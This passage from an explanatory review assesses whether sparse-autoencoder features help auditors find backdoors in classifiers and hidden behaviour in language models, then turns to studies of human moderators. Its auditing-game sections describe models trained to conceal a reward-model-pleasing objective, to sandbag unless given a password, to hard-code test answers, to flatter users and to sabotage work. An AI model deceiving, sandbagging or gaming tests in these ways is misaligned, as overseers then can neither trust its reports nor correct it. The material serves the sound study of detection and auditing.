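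The project also found, as Tiwari and colleagues had in Gemma, that an accurate probe could fail to show what the model's answer depended on. At one place in AASIST, a probe could tell genuine from fake speech almost perfectly, but pushing a genuine clip's activations along the probe's direction left the model's probability of "genuine" at 0.997. Pushing them equally far along the difference between the average activations for fake and genuine clips lowered it to 0.033. At most of the other places where the test was valid, the probe's direction had some effect, though a weaker one than the difference in averages.

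### What production filters used in 2026

Companies that publish details of their misuse monitors have mostly chosen probes that don't rely on named features. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic and used less than a fortieth of the computation of the team's earlier single classifier.

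Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, so probes that use raw activations can also fail on unfamiliar data. New probe designs improved performance on long prompts. Sending the least certain 8% of cases to a language model reduced errors further.

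The newest of these monitors uses a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from token to token. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report that it caught 93.1% of harmful passages in conversations with Reflection AI's Beam model, while a language model reading the text caught 72.7%. They set both thresholds so that at most 5% of harmless validation conversations would be flagged. The network also flagged more harmless passages (10.8% against 7.2%), and the language models did better on single requests at low false-alarm rates.

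Alfano and colleagues also tabulate earlier designs, including those from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Every one learns a linear function or a small neural network directly from the activations, and none uses named features. The developers chose these designs for accuracy, speed and cost, and auditors have other needs, so the choice doesn't show whether feature labels are accurate. An auditor of such a filter will usually find a score without named features to explain it.

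If the filter is a linear probe, the auditor can add names afterwards. With an SAE for the same layer, the probe's score, $v \cdot x + b$, splits exactly into three parts:

$$s(x) = (b + v \cdot c) + \sum_i f_i\,(v \cdot d_i) + v \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

The score is the sum of a constant, the named features' contributions, and a remainder from whatever the SAE failed to copy. Suppose a filter flags prompts that score above 1, and one prompt scores 3.0, with −1.0 from the constant, 1.5 from named features and 2.5 from the remainder. Without the remainder, the score would be 0.5, below the threshold, so even perfect labels couldn't explain the flag. Calculating the remainder for a few hundred flagged prompts takes little effort and is worth doing before reading any labels.

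## Can named features reveal a backdoor in a classifier?

A backdoored classifier usually passes ordinary tests. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the typical pattern in text classifiers: the attack succeeds on more than 95% of inputs that contain the trigger, and the classifier behaves correctly on inputs without it, which make up nearly all of an ordinary test set. Suppose a malware detector labels as safe any file that contains a certain string of bytes, and the string occurs in one ordinary file in 100,000, though an attacker would probably choose a rarer one. A test set of 10,000 files has about a 90% chance of not containing the string. If one malicious test file did contain it, the measured error rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice.

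Named features can miss a backdoor for the same reason that a test set can, which is that the inputs may not contain the trigger. An auditor who examines the model's internals doesn't have to wait for the model to make a mistake, but still has to run it on some inputs to compute the features.

### A feature with nothing to respond to

Suppose the malware detector represents the trigger along its own direction. Ordinary files produce no activation along that direction, so learning it would not reduce the training loss of an SAE trained on those files. Even if the SAE did have a feature for the trigger, the labelling software would have no activating examples to describe. The inactive feature wouldn't look suspicious either, since large SAEs can contain many features that seldom or never activate.

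A backdoor's trigger may have no direction of its own and instead switch on something the detector already represents, such as "file from a trusted publisher". The auditor would find that feature, see that its label was correct and not investigate further. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that work roughly like this. A trigger phrase makes them switch from English to French or German, using components that they already use for ordinary language.

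### Searching for the trigger instead

Trigger synthesis doesn't depend on having the right inputs, because the software builds them. For an image classifier, it starts with a random patch $p$, pastes it onto many ordinary images $x$, and adjusts the patch step by step to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log P(t \mid x \oplus p)\right] - \lambda R(p)$$

Here $x \oplus p$ is the image with the patch on it, $P(t \mid \cdot)$ is the probability the classifier gives to class $t$, and $R(p)$ is a penalty for patches that are large or look like noise. If one small patch turns nearly every image into class $t$, that patch may resemble a trigger. The auditor needs no examples of the trigger, but has to repeat the search for every class unless they know the attacker's target.

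The method can raise false alarms because a carefully made patch can fool a clean classifier too. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) reports a test on ten clean and ten poisoned networks. At one threshold, the method flagged 94% of the poisoned networks and 50% of the clean ones. The paper attributes the false alarms to accidental backdoors in the clean networks. That may be right, but a flag that is only 1.9 times as likely on a poisoned network as on a clean one is weak evidence of sabotage.

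### Twelve triggers and a thousand people

In 2023, Casper, Li and colleagues ran an early experiment on whether such tools help people. For *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, they planted 12 backdoors in ResNet-50, a standard classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face; four were visual styles applied to the whole image, such as the look of jellybeans; and four were everyday objects in the photograph, such as a fork. The patches and styles worked at least 82% of the time, and the objects 31% to 43%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points, which an auditor would notice only by comparing the classifier with the original.

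The team first tested 16 input attribution tools on images that already contained a patch trigger, an advantage no auditor would have. They compared the pixels each tool highlighted with the patch's true position. Most tools struggled to beat an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without using the classifier.

In the main test, nine synthesis methods, two of them new, each produced ten images per trigger. The team recruited 1,000 participants in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from one method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each trigger, participants chose which of eight options the images most resembled, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table averages the published results by type of trigger.

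| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches made by adjusting an image generator's internal values | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Patches made by retraining the generator (new) | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| Natural images that act like those patches (new) | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Picture of the output class, smooth encoding | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Patches made pixel by pixel | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
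| Pictures of internal neurons, smooth encoding | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| TABOR, an earlier backdoor detector | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Picture of the output class, frequency encoding | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Pictures of internal neurons, frequency encoding | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The pictures of internal neurons are the closest thing here to named internal features. Casper and colleagues ran ordinary images through the classifier, doubled each neuron's activation in turn, and kept the ten neurons that most raised the score of the attacker's target class. With the smooth encoding, participants identified the trigger 24% of the time from pictures of these neurons, compared with 37% from a picture of the output class itself. The team suggests that several neurons represent a trigger jointly, and that many of the chosen neurons had little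 to do with it. An SAE might help when a trigger is spread across neurons, but it wouldn't help the auditor choose the relevant features, because the auditor would still be selecting them using images without the trigger.

A real audit would be harder than this. Casper and colleagues aimed the methods at the correct target class and always included the right answer among the participants' eight options. They also point out that planting a backdoor tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and output, so natural faults may be harder to find.

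### Named concepts and a clean copy

A follow-up competition invited other researchers to do better on the same classifier. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that one entry beat the 49% record with an improved version of the retrained generator, though style triggers were still hard to identify. Entrants could also use any method to look for four secret triggers, all everyday objects. Two of the five entries identified all four, two identified three, and one identified only one.

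TextCAVs, one of the two perfect entries, worked with named concepts. It adapts the concept vectors of TCAV so that the auditor needs only a word, with no example images. CLIP, a model that represents text and images in a shared space, turns a word such as "carrot" into a vector, and a trained linear map converts that vector into a direction $v$ in the classifier's activations. The score for the concept is

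$$S = v \cdot \nabla_a s_t$$

where $\nabla_a s_t$ is the gradient of the target class's score with respect to the activations. $S$ estimates how much the score would rise if the image contained more of the concept. The software calculates it for a long list of words in both the suspect classifier and a clean one, then ranks the words by the difference. Sensitivity to drumsticks would be normal for the class "drum", so a clean classifier should show it too and the subtraction should remove it. Sensitivity to carrots was the backdoor.

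This is the best result for names in a backdoored classifier, and it avoids the problem of silent features because a gradient can reveal sensitivity to a concept that isn't in the image. An auditor could do the same calculation with the direction of an inactive SAE feature, if the SAE had learned that direction. But TextCAVs was tested under favourable conditions, with a clean classifier for comparison, known target classes, and common objects with common names as triggers. A trigger in a malware file could be a string of bytes, which wouldn't appear in a list of English words.

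### Which of two classifiers is compromised?

In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) turned the comparison with a clean model into a game. They call it differential auditing in the title of the 2026 conference version, *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*. One team trained pairs of small image classifiers. One classifier in each pair was sound, and the other labelled almost any picture containing a certain coloured mark as a truck. The two classifiers' accuracy on ordinary images differed by 0.4% on average. A second team had to pick the compromised one, so guessing would be right half the time.

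The second team compared internal features using crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two models at once so that features found in only one of them stand out. With this method, the team picked the right classifier in 9 of 15 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well 30% of the time. Pictures of the features found in only one classifier showed nothing recognisable. When the team fed in images with the trigger, some features clearly corresponded to it, but the team had no reliable way to identify those features beforehand.

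Integrated gradients, an input attribution method, got 11 of 15 right, which is suggestive but could be luck. The best method tested how easily each classifier could be fooled. The software changed each image's pixels slightly in the direction that most raised the score of a wrong class, and the team judged the more easily fooled classifier to be the compromised one. They were right for 82% of 50 pairs. After a hint that trucks were over-represented in the compromised training data, they looked only at changes towards "truck" and got every pair right.

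Even then, the altered images didn't reveal the mark. The test also isn't specific to backdoors. In another round, it distinguished an ordinary classifier from one trained to resist such changes, although neither had a backdoor. An auditor would therefore need a clean classifier trained in the same way for comparison, or they might mistake ordinary fragility for a backdoor. The game also doesn't measure the false alarm rate, because one classifier in each pair was always compromised.

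### SAE features in backdoored language models

Most tests of SAEs on backdoors have used language models, and *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) describes even that use as largely unexplored. The experiments below include one text-classification task and no malware detectors.

If an auditor already knows the trigger, some features can detect it almost perfectly. Antoun and colleagues measured how well each feature separated prompts containing the trigger from translation requests and general text. In the larger, 8-billion-parameter model, the best features had an F1 score of 1.0 when about 1% of the SAE's training examples contained the trigger. When only 0.02% did, the best score was about 0.95 in a middle layer but below 0.3 in a later one.

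Ablating some of the features that detected the trigger perfectly had no effect on the switch to French, but others did control it. In one SAE, ablating the selected features cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%.

To imitate an audit without the trigger, the team also trained SAEs on text that never contained it. Some features still separated triggered prompts from the others fairly well, with F1 scores up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but the team needed triggered prompts to identify these features. The SAEs whose features best steered the model into French or German also failed to copy most of the backdoor. Replacing the activations with the SAE's copy reduced the triggered switch to 16% for French and to zero for German, so the missing signal was in the part of the activations that no named feature covers.

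A clean reference model makes the search easier. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* trained SAEs on the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and those of the original model. The fine-tuned model had a backdoor triggered by the year 2024, like the one described earlier. The best feature activated on 25% of the 500 triggered prompts and on none of the 2,000 others. No feature could have scored above 25%, because the scoring counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of prompts, which is 125 of 2,500. The lack of false alarms is less impressive than it looks, because the experiment used the trigger labels to choose the best of several thousand features. Crosscoders, which also had access to both models, found almost nothing.

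Needing the trigger would be less of a problem if different backdoors used the same features, because an auditor could learn those features from known backdoors. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that backdoors do use some of the same features. The team gave the same triggered prompts to clean and backdoored versions of a model and looked for the features that changed most. In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of three backdoors. A different backdoor made the model misclassify the sentiment of a text, and suppressing one of the five features cut its success by 96%. When the same kind of backdoor was created by editing the weights directly, suppressing the most effective of the five cut its success by only 42%.

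Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a detector on ten features from one backdoor, and it recognised triggered prompts for other backdoors better than detectors built on raw activations did. Such a detector could help monitor a deployed filter, where an attacker will eventually send the trigger. It is much less useful before deployment, because it classifies prompts and an auditor with only ordinary prompts has no triggered ones to test.

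### Looking for traces in the weights

Government-funded research on backdoors has mostly used methods that don't depend on labelled features. TrojAI, a long-running American programme, covered image classifiers, language models and cybersecurity models. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), it settled on two such methods, trigger synthesis and weight analysis. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters.

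Weight analysis can still identify a token from a backdoor's trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measures how strongly fine-tuning changed a language model's processing of each token in its vocabulary, then compares those changes with the changes in several clean fine-tuned models. The top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models. An auditor can test such a token immediately by putting it in a prompt, without first checking whether a feature's label is accurate.

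An early version of the method raised false alarms on two of six clean models, and a version that corrected for the overall size of the weight changes raised none. With only six clean models tested, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 39%. The method needs the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. Khilar also found that an attacker who prepares for the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

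Khilar cites a trigger search that runs the suspect language model and found 36 of 41 backdoors with no false alarms. Khilar also cites an attempt with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that worked on toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones.

All these rates may be higher than they would be in a real audit. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training a language model on a narrow topic leaves strong biases in its activations, which simple tools can read. *Diff Mining* (2026) relays the argument that such models are too easy to detect to serve as realistic tests. A backdoor that entered a moderation filter along with millions of ordinary training examples might leave a much fainter trace.

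### What a clean result rules out

A search that finds nothing is evidence only against the triggers it would probably have found. With the images from all nine synthesis methods, Casper's participants identified 81% of the object triggers and 8% of the style triggers. If the same methods revealed no trigger in another image classifier, that would be some evidence against an object trigger but almost none against a style trigger.

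An unremarkable list of features from ordinary inputs is weak evidence that a malware detector has no backdoor, because a backdoored detector would produce a similar list when its trigger was absent. The auditor could make a clean result more informative by planting harmless triggers in some copies of the detector, leaving other copies clean, and asking a colleague to search them all without knowing which is which. If the colleague finds 18 of 20 byte-string triggers but only 2 of 20 triggers based on file layout, then finding nothing in the real detector is decent evidence against a byte-string trigger but very little evidence against a layout trigger. The clean copies would show how often the colleague reports a trigger that isn't there. Freshly planted triggers may be easier to find than real ones, so the detection rates are probably too high.

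Khilar summarises proofs that, for certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can include a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, even with full access to those weights. The proofs don't cover an attacker who can only tamper with training data, and one recent paper argues that backdoors planted through training data can be reconstructed from the weights. A search that finds no backdoor is therefore more reassuring for a filter that a company trained itself, on data that outsiders might have altered, than for weights from a stranger.

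## Do named features help auditors find hidden behaviour in controlled exercises?

In an auditing game, a red team trains a model to have an unwanted behaviour, and a blue team investigates the model without knowing what it is. Unlike Pando's auditors, a blue team can question the model and pursue or abandon hunches as it goes. A game can therefore test whether features help an auditor come up with the right hypothesis. The most informative games about labelled features used chat models, not classifiers.

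### Anthropic's model with a secret

Anthropic ran the best-known exercise in 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the red team trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, which are separate networks that score a language model's answers during training, even where users would prefer something else. The team invented 52 reward-model biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes regardless of the dish, and taught Claude about them. It then trained Claude to hide its objective when asked.

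The model learned about the biases largely from invented documents describing them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that one bias was to give a very low score to any answer admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour, so keeping the objective secret was part of the objective.

Four teams of researchers then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and a sample of its training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not find it despite extensive efforts.

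SAE features were one way to find the hidden objective. Researchers found features linked to it that activated even when the question was harmless. They looked at the token that opens the assistant's reply, before the model had written any of its answer, so the active features could not simply reflect what the answer said.

Such a feature is only a lead, and the auditor still has to test it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a July 2025 report on AI agents that played the same game, describes an agent that used interpretability tools to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then tested the guess and confirmed it. An auditor who collects several odd habits like this can look for what they have in common.

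Researchers could also uncover the hidden biases without reading activations. The red team had trained Claude to hide them when writing as the assistant, but not when writing as the user. When researchers made the model write the user's next message, it revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples. When they had it complete a third-person description of the assistant's odd behaviour, it did so in 11.4%. Both techniques require control over the exact text the model receives, which someone with the weights has but someone using an ordinary chat interface usually doesn't.

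### Features or training data?

The three successful teams had activations, training data and full control over the prompt, and the fourth team probably had none of these. No team had the weights without the data, so we can't tell from the result which advantage mattered. There were also only four teams, so if access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access.

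Access to the training data must have helped auditors a great deal, because it included documents that stated the planted biases outright. An auditor who noticed chocolate in a curry recipe could search the data for chocolate and might find a document explaining why it was there. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Anthropic had also trained the SAE in the original game on the planted documents, so it had a good chance of learning a feature for the hidden behaviour.

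To see what an SAE finds without that help, they planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and used a public SAE that Goodfire had trained on the ordinary version. They added up each feature's activation at the start of the assistant's reply over all the prompts in one of their training sets, then read the 20 features with the highest totals.

One of the 20 features activated wherever the model acted on a bias, for example when it put a country's population in brackets, added needless decimal places or recommended a film. The feature also activated on the planted documents. It therefore connected habits that look unrelated in the model's outputs, as an auditor would hope.

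The feature's name would have helped less. In the ordinary model, the feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, and to text about machine learning. An auditor who read that description would have little reason to suspect an obsession with reward models. The researchers already knew about the obsession when they picked the feature, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a blue team.

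AI agents provide better evidence about individual tools than human teams do, because many copies of an agent can play the same game from the same starting point, while a human team can play only once. Anthropic's agent could chat with the model, search the training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. Anthropic developed and tested the agents on the same game, so they might do worse on a new one.

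Later agents solved this game without the training data, but they read free-text descriptions of activations instead of SAE labels (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The activations can therefore hold enough information to solve it. Nobody has yet shown that a list of named features is enough without the training data.

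### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

An exercise with only one hidden behaviour can't show how often features help auditors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team planted each behaviour in four ways. Half of the models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and half from documents that described it. The team then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

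The auditor was an investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the audited model in all 13 set-ups and had an extra tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The team repeated this 16 times for each audited model, for a total of 896 runs per set-up.

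| Extra tool | Access | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None, only chat | black-box | 35.5% |
| Completing text fragments, written in bulk by a second model | black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, in bulk | black-box | 53.2% |
| Continuing from forced opening words, in bulk | black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing the prompts | black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
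| Summaries of conversations by Petri, another auditing agent | black-box | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | white-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools rely on many varied prompts. A second language model writes 20 or 100 of them, following a hint from the agent if there is one, and the agent reads all the responses. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat.

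SAE features gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. The SAE tool ran the audited model on 50 generic prompts and listed the 50 most active features at each token. The agent couldn't choose the prompts, so it could miss behaviour that appears only in particular conversations. For example, some models gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped with these models. But when the bulk tool had two of them write user messages, the messages came from fictional Anthropic employees, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on one model and 15 of 16 on the other.

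The raw lists of features were too long and noisy for the agent, so the team used a language model to filter them. It removed features for low-level or syntactic patterns, then removed whole positions where the remaining features had no common theme. This filtering is sensible when the hidden behaviour is flattery or political bias, but in an audit of a toxicity filter it would probably remove the "formatting marks" feature.

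### One case where the features helped

One model had learned to be sceptical about AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The features the tool listed concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked the model about AI policy until its bias became clear. This is how supporters of feature labels hope they will help, by suggesting topics that an auditor wouldn't otherwise raise.

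A jump from 1 to 8 would happen by luck in fewer than 1% of such comparisons, but Sheshadri and colleagues chose this example from 56 models, and it was one of the 12 on which they had tuned their tools, including the SAE filter. The features matched the behaviour, so the gain was probably real, though it might have been smaller on a new model. Black-box tools did better. Completing text fragments and forcing opening words each found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

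The black-box tools' lead depended on how the behaviours got into the models. Completing text fragments worked in 87% and 83% of runs on the two groups of models that had learned from documents. The average for the models that had learned from conversations works out to about 31%, below the overall rate for chat. The fragments resemble the documents, so this tool may work largely by getting a model to repeat the kind of text it trained on. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

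AuditBench is therefore good evidence that a fixed list of SAE features gave this agent little help, but weaker evidence that the same black-box tools would do better at finding a fault nobody had planted.

### Why true evidence went to waste

While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues tested the tools' output without an investigator agent. They showed the output to a language model that knew the planted behaviour and asked whether the output pointed to that behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but failed to improve the agent's results, which the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

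The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could set the model's opening words, it often chose ones the model would probably have written anyway. The bulk tools avoided these problems by producing varied prompts automatically.

Tools also distracted the agent from approaches that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue topics from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Pushing the model's activations towards honesty made it report faults that it didn't have, and the agents followed up these false reports. A list of features can waste an auditor's time in the same way, because most of its labels are unrelated to the fault.

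Agents sometimes read the right evidence but failed to reach the right hypothesis. Some models cheated on coding tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The SAE tool listed a relevant feature, "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for cheating. The connection is obvious to someone who already knows the answer, but the label also fits hundreds of other hypotheses. Agents misread behavioural evidence too. Petri's summaries described one model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, and the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

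*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) finds similar weaknesses when agents choose the inputs themselves. In each of its 20 tasks, an agent must find the feature for a given concept among more than 131,000 in Gemma 2 9B by comparing texts that contain the concept with texts that don't. Agents often misread their measurements and confused a text's format with its concept. Such an agent could easily mistake a bold-text feature for a threat feature if most of the threats it compared were in bold.

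A stronger agent might make better use of the features, but the best evidence so far is discouraging. Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that nobody had planted and found that SAE features didn't help even Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable agent. They had chosen SAEs and two other tools because all three had helped in earlier games with fine-tuned models, but the other two didn't help either. Some outputs pointed to the right cause, but others missed it or misled the agent. The researchers note that most of these behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and that more sophisticated behaviour might have clearer features.

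### When some of the models are innocent

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and an agent can succeed even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often a tool would wrongly flag a model that has no hidden behaviour, which an auditor needs to know before making an accusation.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute game about sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. A red team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest. The red team also gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

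A blue team of three or four people audited five models, three honest and two underperforming. It had 160 hours of staff time to read transcripts, try different prompts and train linear probes for deception. It identified one of the underperforming models, missed the other and wrongly suspected all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it judged two of the five correctly. Both results are worse than the average of 2.5 correct that coin tosses would give.

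One of the honest models was a copy of a small public model, made to look larger by adding layers that did nothing. The team expected a model that size to perform better, so they found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

The probes did better than the prompts and transcripts. They gave one underperforming model high deception scores on many tests, but they also responded to double negatives, so the team didn't rely on them. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models, though the team ran out of time to try this on one of them during the game. The same training raised an honest model's score on one test by ten percentage points, and the team kept suspecting that model.

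Nobody used SAEs during the game, because training one for each model would have taken too long. Taylor and colleagues tried them afterwards, when they knew which models were underperforming. Both were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, so Goodfire's public SAE fitted them reasonably well. During the tests, some of their most active features had labels about programming errors, hedging or refusal. In the unaltered Llama, more of the most active features concerned mathematical and logical reasoning.

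A feature labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information" also looked promising. After adjusting for its level in ordinary chat, the researchers found it was more active in one of the models when that model underperformed than when they supplied the password. But the blue team couldn't have made this comparison because it didn't have the password. The feature also wasn't among the most active, and its strength correlated only weakly with how much the model underperformed.

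An auditor could easily have misread such labels in the unaltered Llama. Its most active feature during the tests was "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although the model didn't openly refuse anything. Because this feature wasn't among the top 20 in ordinary chat, a blue team could have concluded that the model was deliberately withholding answers on the tests.

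Refusal features were prominent in models with and without hidden behaviour, so finding one would hardly change the odds that a model had any. An auditor who examined only the suspect model couldn't know this. Taylor and colleagues didn't run the SAE on the game's three honest models, so the false-positive rate is unknown.

The researchers were divided over whether SAEs would have helped the blue team. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a short summary of the project, describes SAEs more positively, as useful for identifying sandbagging but fragile. The researchers' divided opinion fits the evidence better, because they knew the answers and tested none of the decoys.

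### From AI auditors to human ones

People may benefit more from features than these agents did. All three human teams with weights and data found the objective Anthropic had hidden, while a single agent with similar tools found it in 13% of runs. The comparison isn't quite fair because the humans worked in teams. But Anthropic acknowledges that its agents lose track during long investigations in ways that people wouldn't, so their results are poor evidence about which tools would help a human auditor.

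A later game, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), used three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, a summary and average scores for each model. On its own, the agent exposed one of the three saboteurs. A human researcher then classified all five models correctly after spending up to two hours reading the most suspicious conversations.

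The agent had already flagged nearly all the incriminating conversations individually, but the averages and the overall summary obscured them. The researcher didn't use SAE features, so this success isn't evidence that those features help. It does show that auditors can fail to use evidence they already have even without white-box tools, and that a human reader can sometimes correct this. These saboteurs were also fairly easy to catch, because the red team hadn't trained them to hide what they were doing.

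Human auditors can also be too suspicious. In the sandbagging game, the blue team knew some models might be cheating and found suspicious signs in all three honest ones. A long list of feature labels would have given the team more to be suspicious about. Neither of the human games with concealed behaviour compared teams that differed only in their access to features, so neither measured how features affect human auditors.

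### From chat models to filters

Many of the tools in these games are meant to get around a model trained to deny its behaviour. An auditor of a toxicity filter doesn't have that problem, because the filter returns a score and can't output false claims about its objectives.

The most successful black-box tools don't work unchanged on a filter, because a filter can't complete a text or write a user's message. An auditor with only black-box access can still adapt the idea by asking a language model for 100 varied posts about a suspected weakness, submitting them all to the filter and reading the ones with surprising scores. Nobody in these games tested this on a filter, so the gain could be smaller than the 16 to 23 percentage points in AuditBench.

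The disappointing result for SAE features applies only partly to filters. An auditor with white-box access to a filter could train an SAE on it, keep the formatting features and run it on wrongly blocked posts instead of generic prompts. AuditBench tested none of this. However, AuditBench used a public SAE with ready-made labels for the model it audited, and most filters have no such SAE. The institute's blue team ruled out SAEs because they cost too much to train.

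Of these findings, the one about the refusal feature in the unaltered Llama applies most directly to filters. Before treating any label as suspicious, an auditor should run the same posts through a filter believed to be sound and see whether the feature is just as active there. Features from separately trained SAEs don't match, so the comparison works best between two versions of one filter that can share an SAE. A company auditing its own filter may have an earlier version to use, but an outside auditor would have to ask for one.

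## Do explanations improve the judgement of moderators and security analysts?

The auditing games did not establish how feature labels affect human auditors, but researchers have run controlled tests of other kinds of explanation, mostly highlighted words or written reasons, on moderators and security analysts. Only one experiment and one small pilot study below used SAE features, so there is better evidence on how people respond to explanations in general than on how they respond to named internal features.

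### Accepting too much and accepting too little

Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. An explanation can reduce one and increase the other.

Suppose a toxicity filter makes the right decision on 90 posts out of 100. A moderator who sees only its scores accepts 80 of the 90 right decisions and overrules six of the ten wrong ones, getting 86 posts right. The company then adds a fluent written reason to every decision. The moderator now accepts 88 of the right decisions but overrules only one of the wrong ones, getting 89 posts right. Accuracy has gone up, and the moderator probably works faster and trusts the filter more. But nine of the filter's ten mistakes now get through, compared with four before. A platform might accept that trade, but an auditor would be much worse off because their job is to find the mistakes.

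Researchers therefore need to measure speed, trust and accuracy separately, and to report accuracy separately for right and wrong outputs. Trust is a particularly poor substitute for accuracy when the explanation contains names. *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) cites 2017 psychological research which found that people were more satisfied with explanations that included a named category. A label such as "threat of violence" might likewise satisfy a moderator, whether or not it is accurate.

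### Professional moderators and highlighted phrases

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) is the best study of working moderators. In it, 25 experienced moderators at Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts, a third in each of three settings. In the first, they saw only the post. In the second, they also saw the policy rule the post had supposedly broken, which the researchers call a generic explanation. In the third, they saw a structured explanation, with phrases in the post highlighted and tagged by role. In a post comparing immigrants to parasites, for example, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and the rest as a dehumanising comparison.

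Moderators took about 18 seconds per post on average, and structured explanations reduced that by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%. Over 800 posts, this would save about 18 minutes out of four hours. Generic explanations made no measurable difference. With structured explanations, 36% of the moderators became significantly faster, 52% didn't change and 12% became slower. All of those who slowed down had worked with structured explanations first, so they may still have been getting used to the posts.

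Accuracy didn't change significantly with either kind of explanation, both overall and on the errors the team deliberately included. These errors were harmless posts (10% of the total) and posts that broke the policy but came with the wrong explanation (another 10%). Each setting produced about 2,000 judgements of harmless posts, so a large increase in overreliance would probably have shown up.

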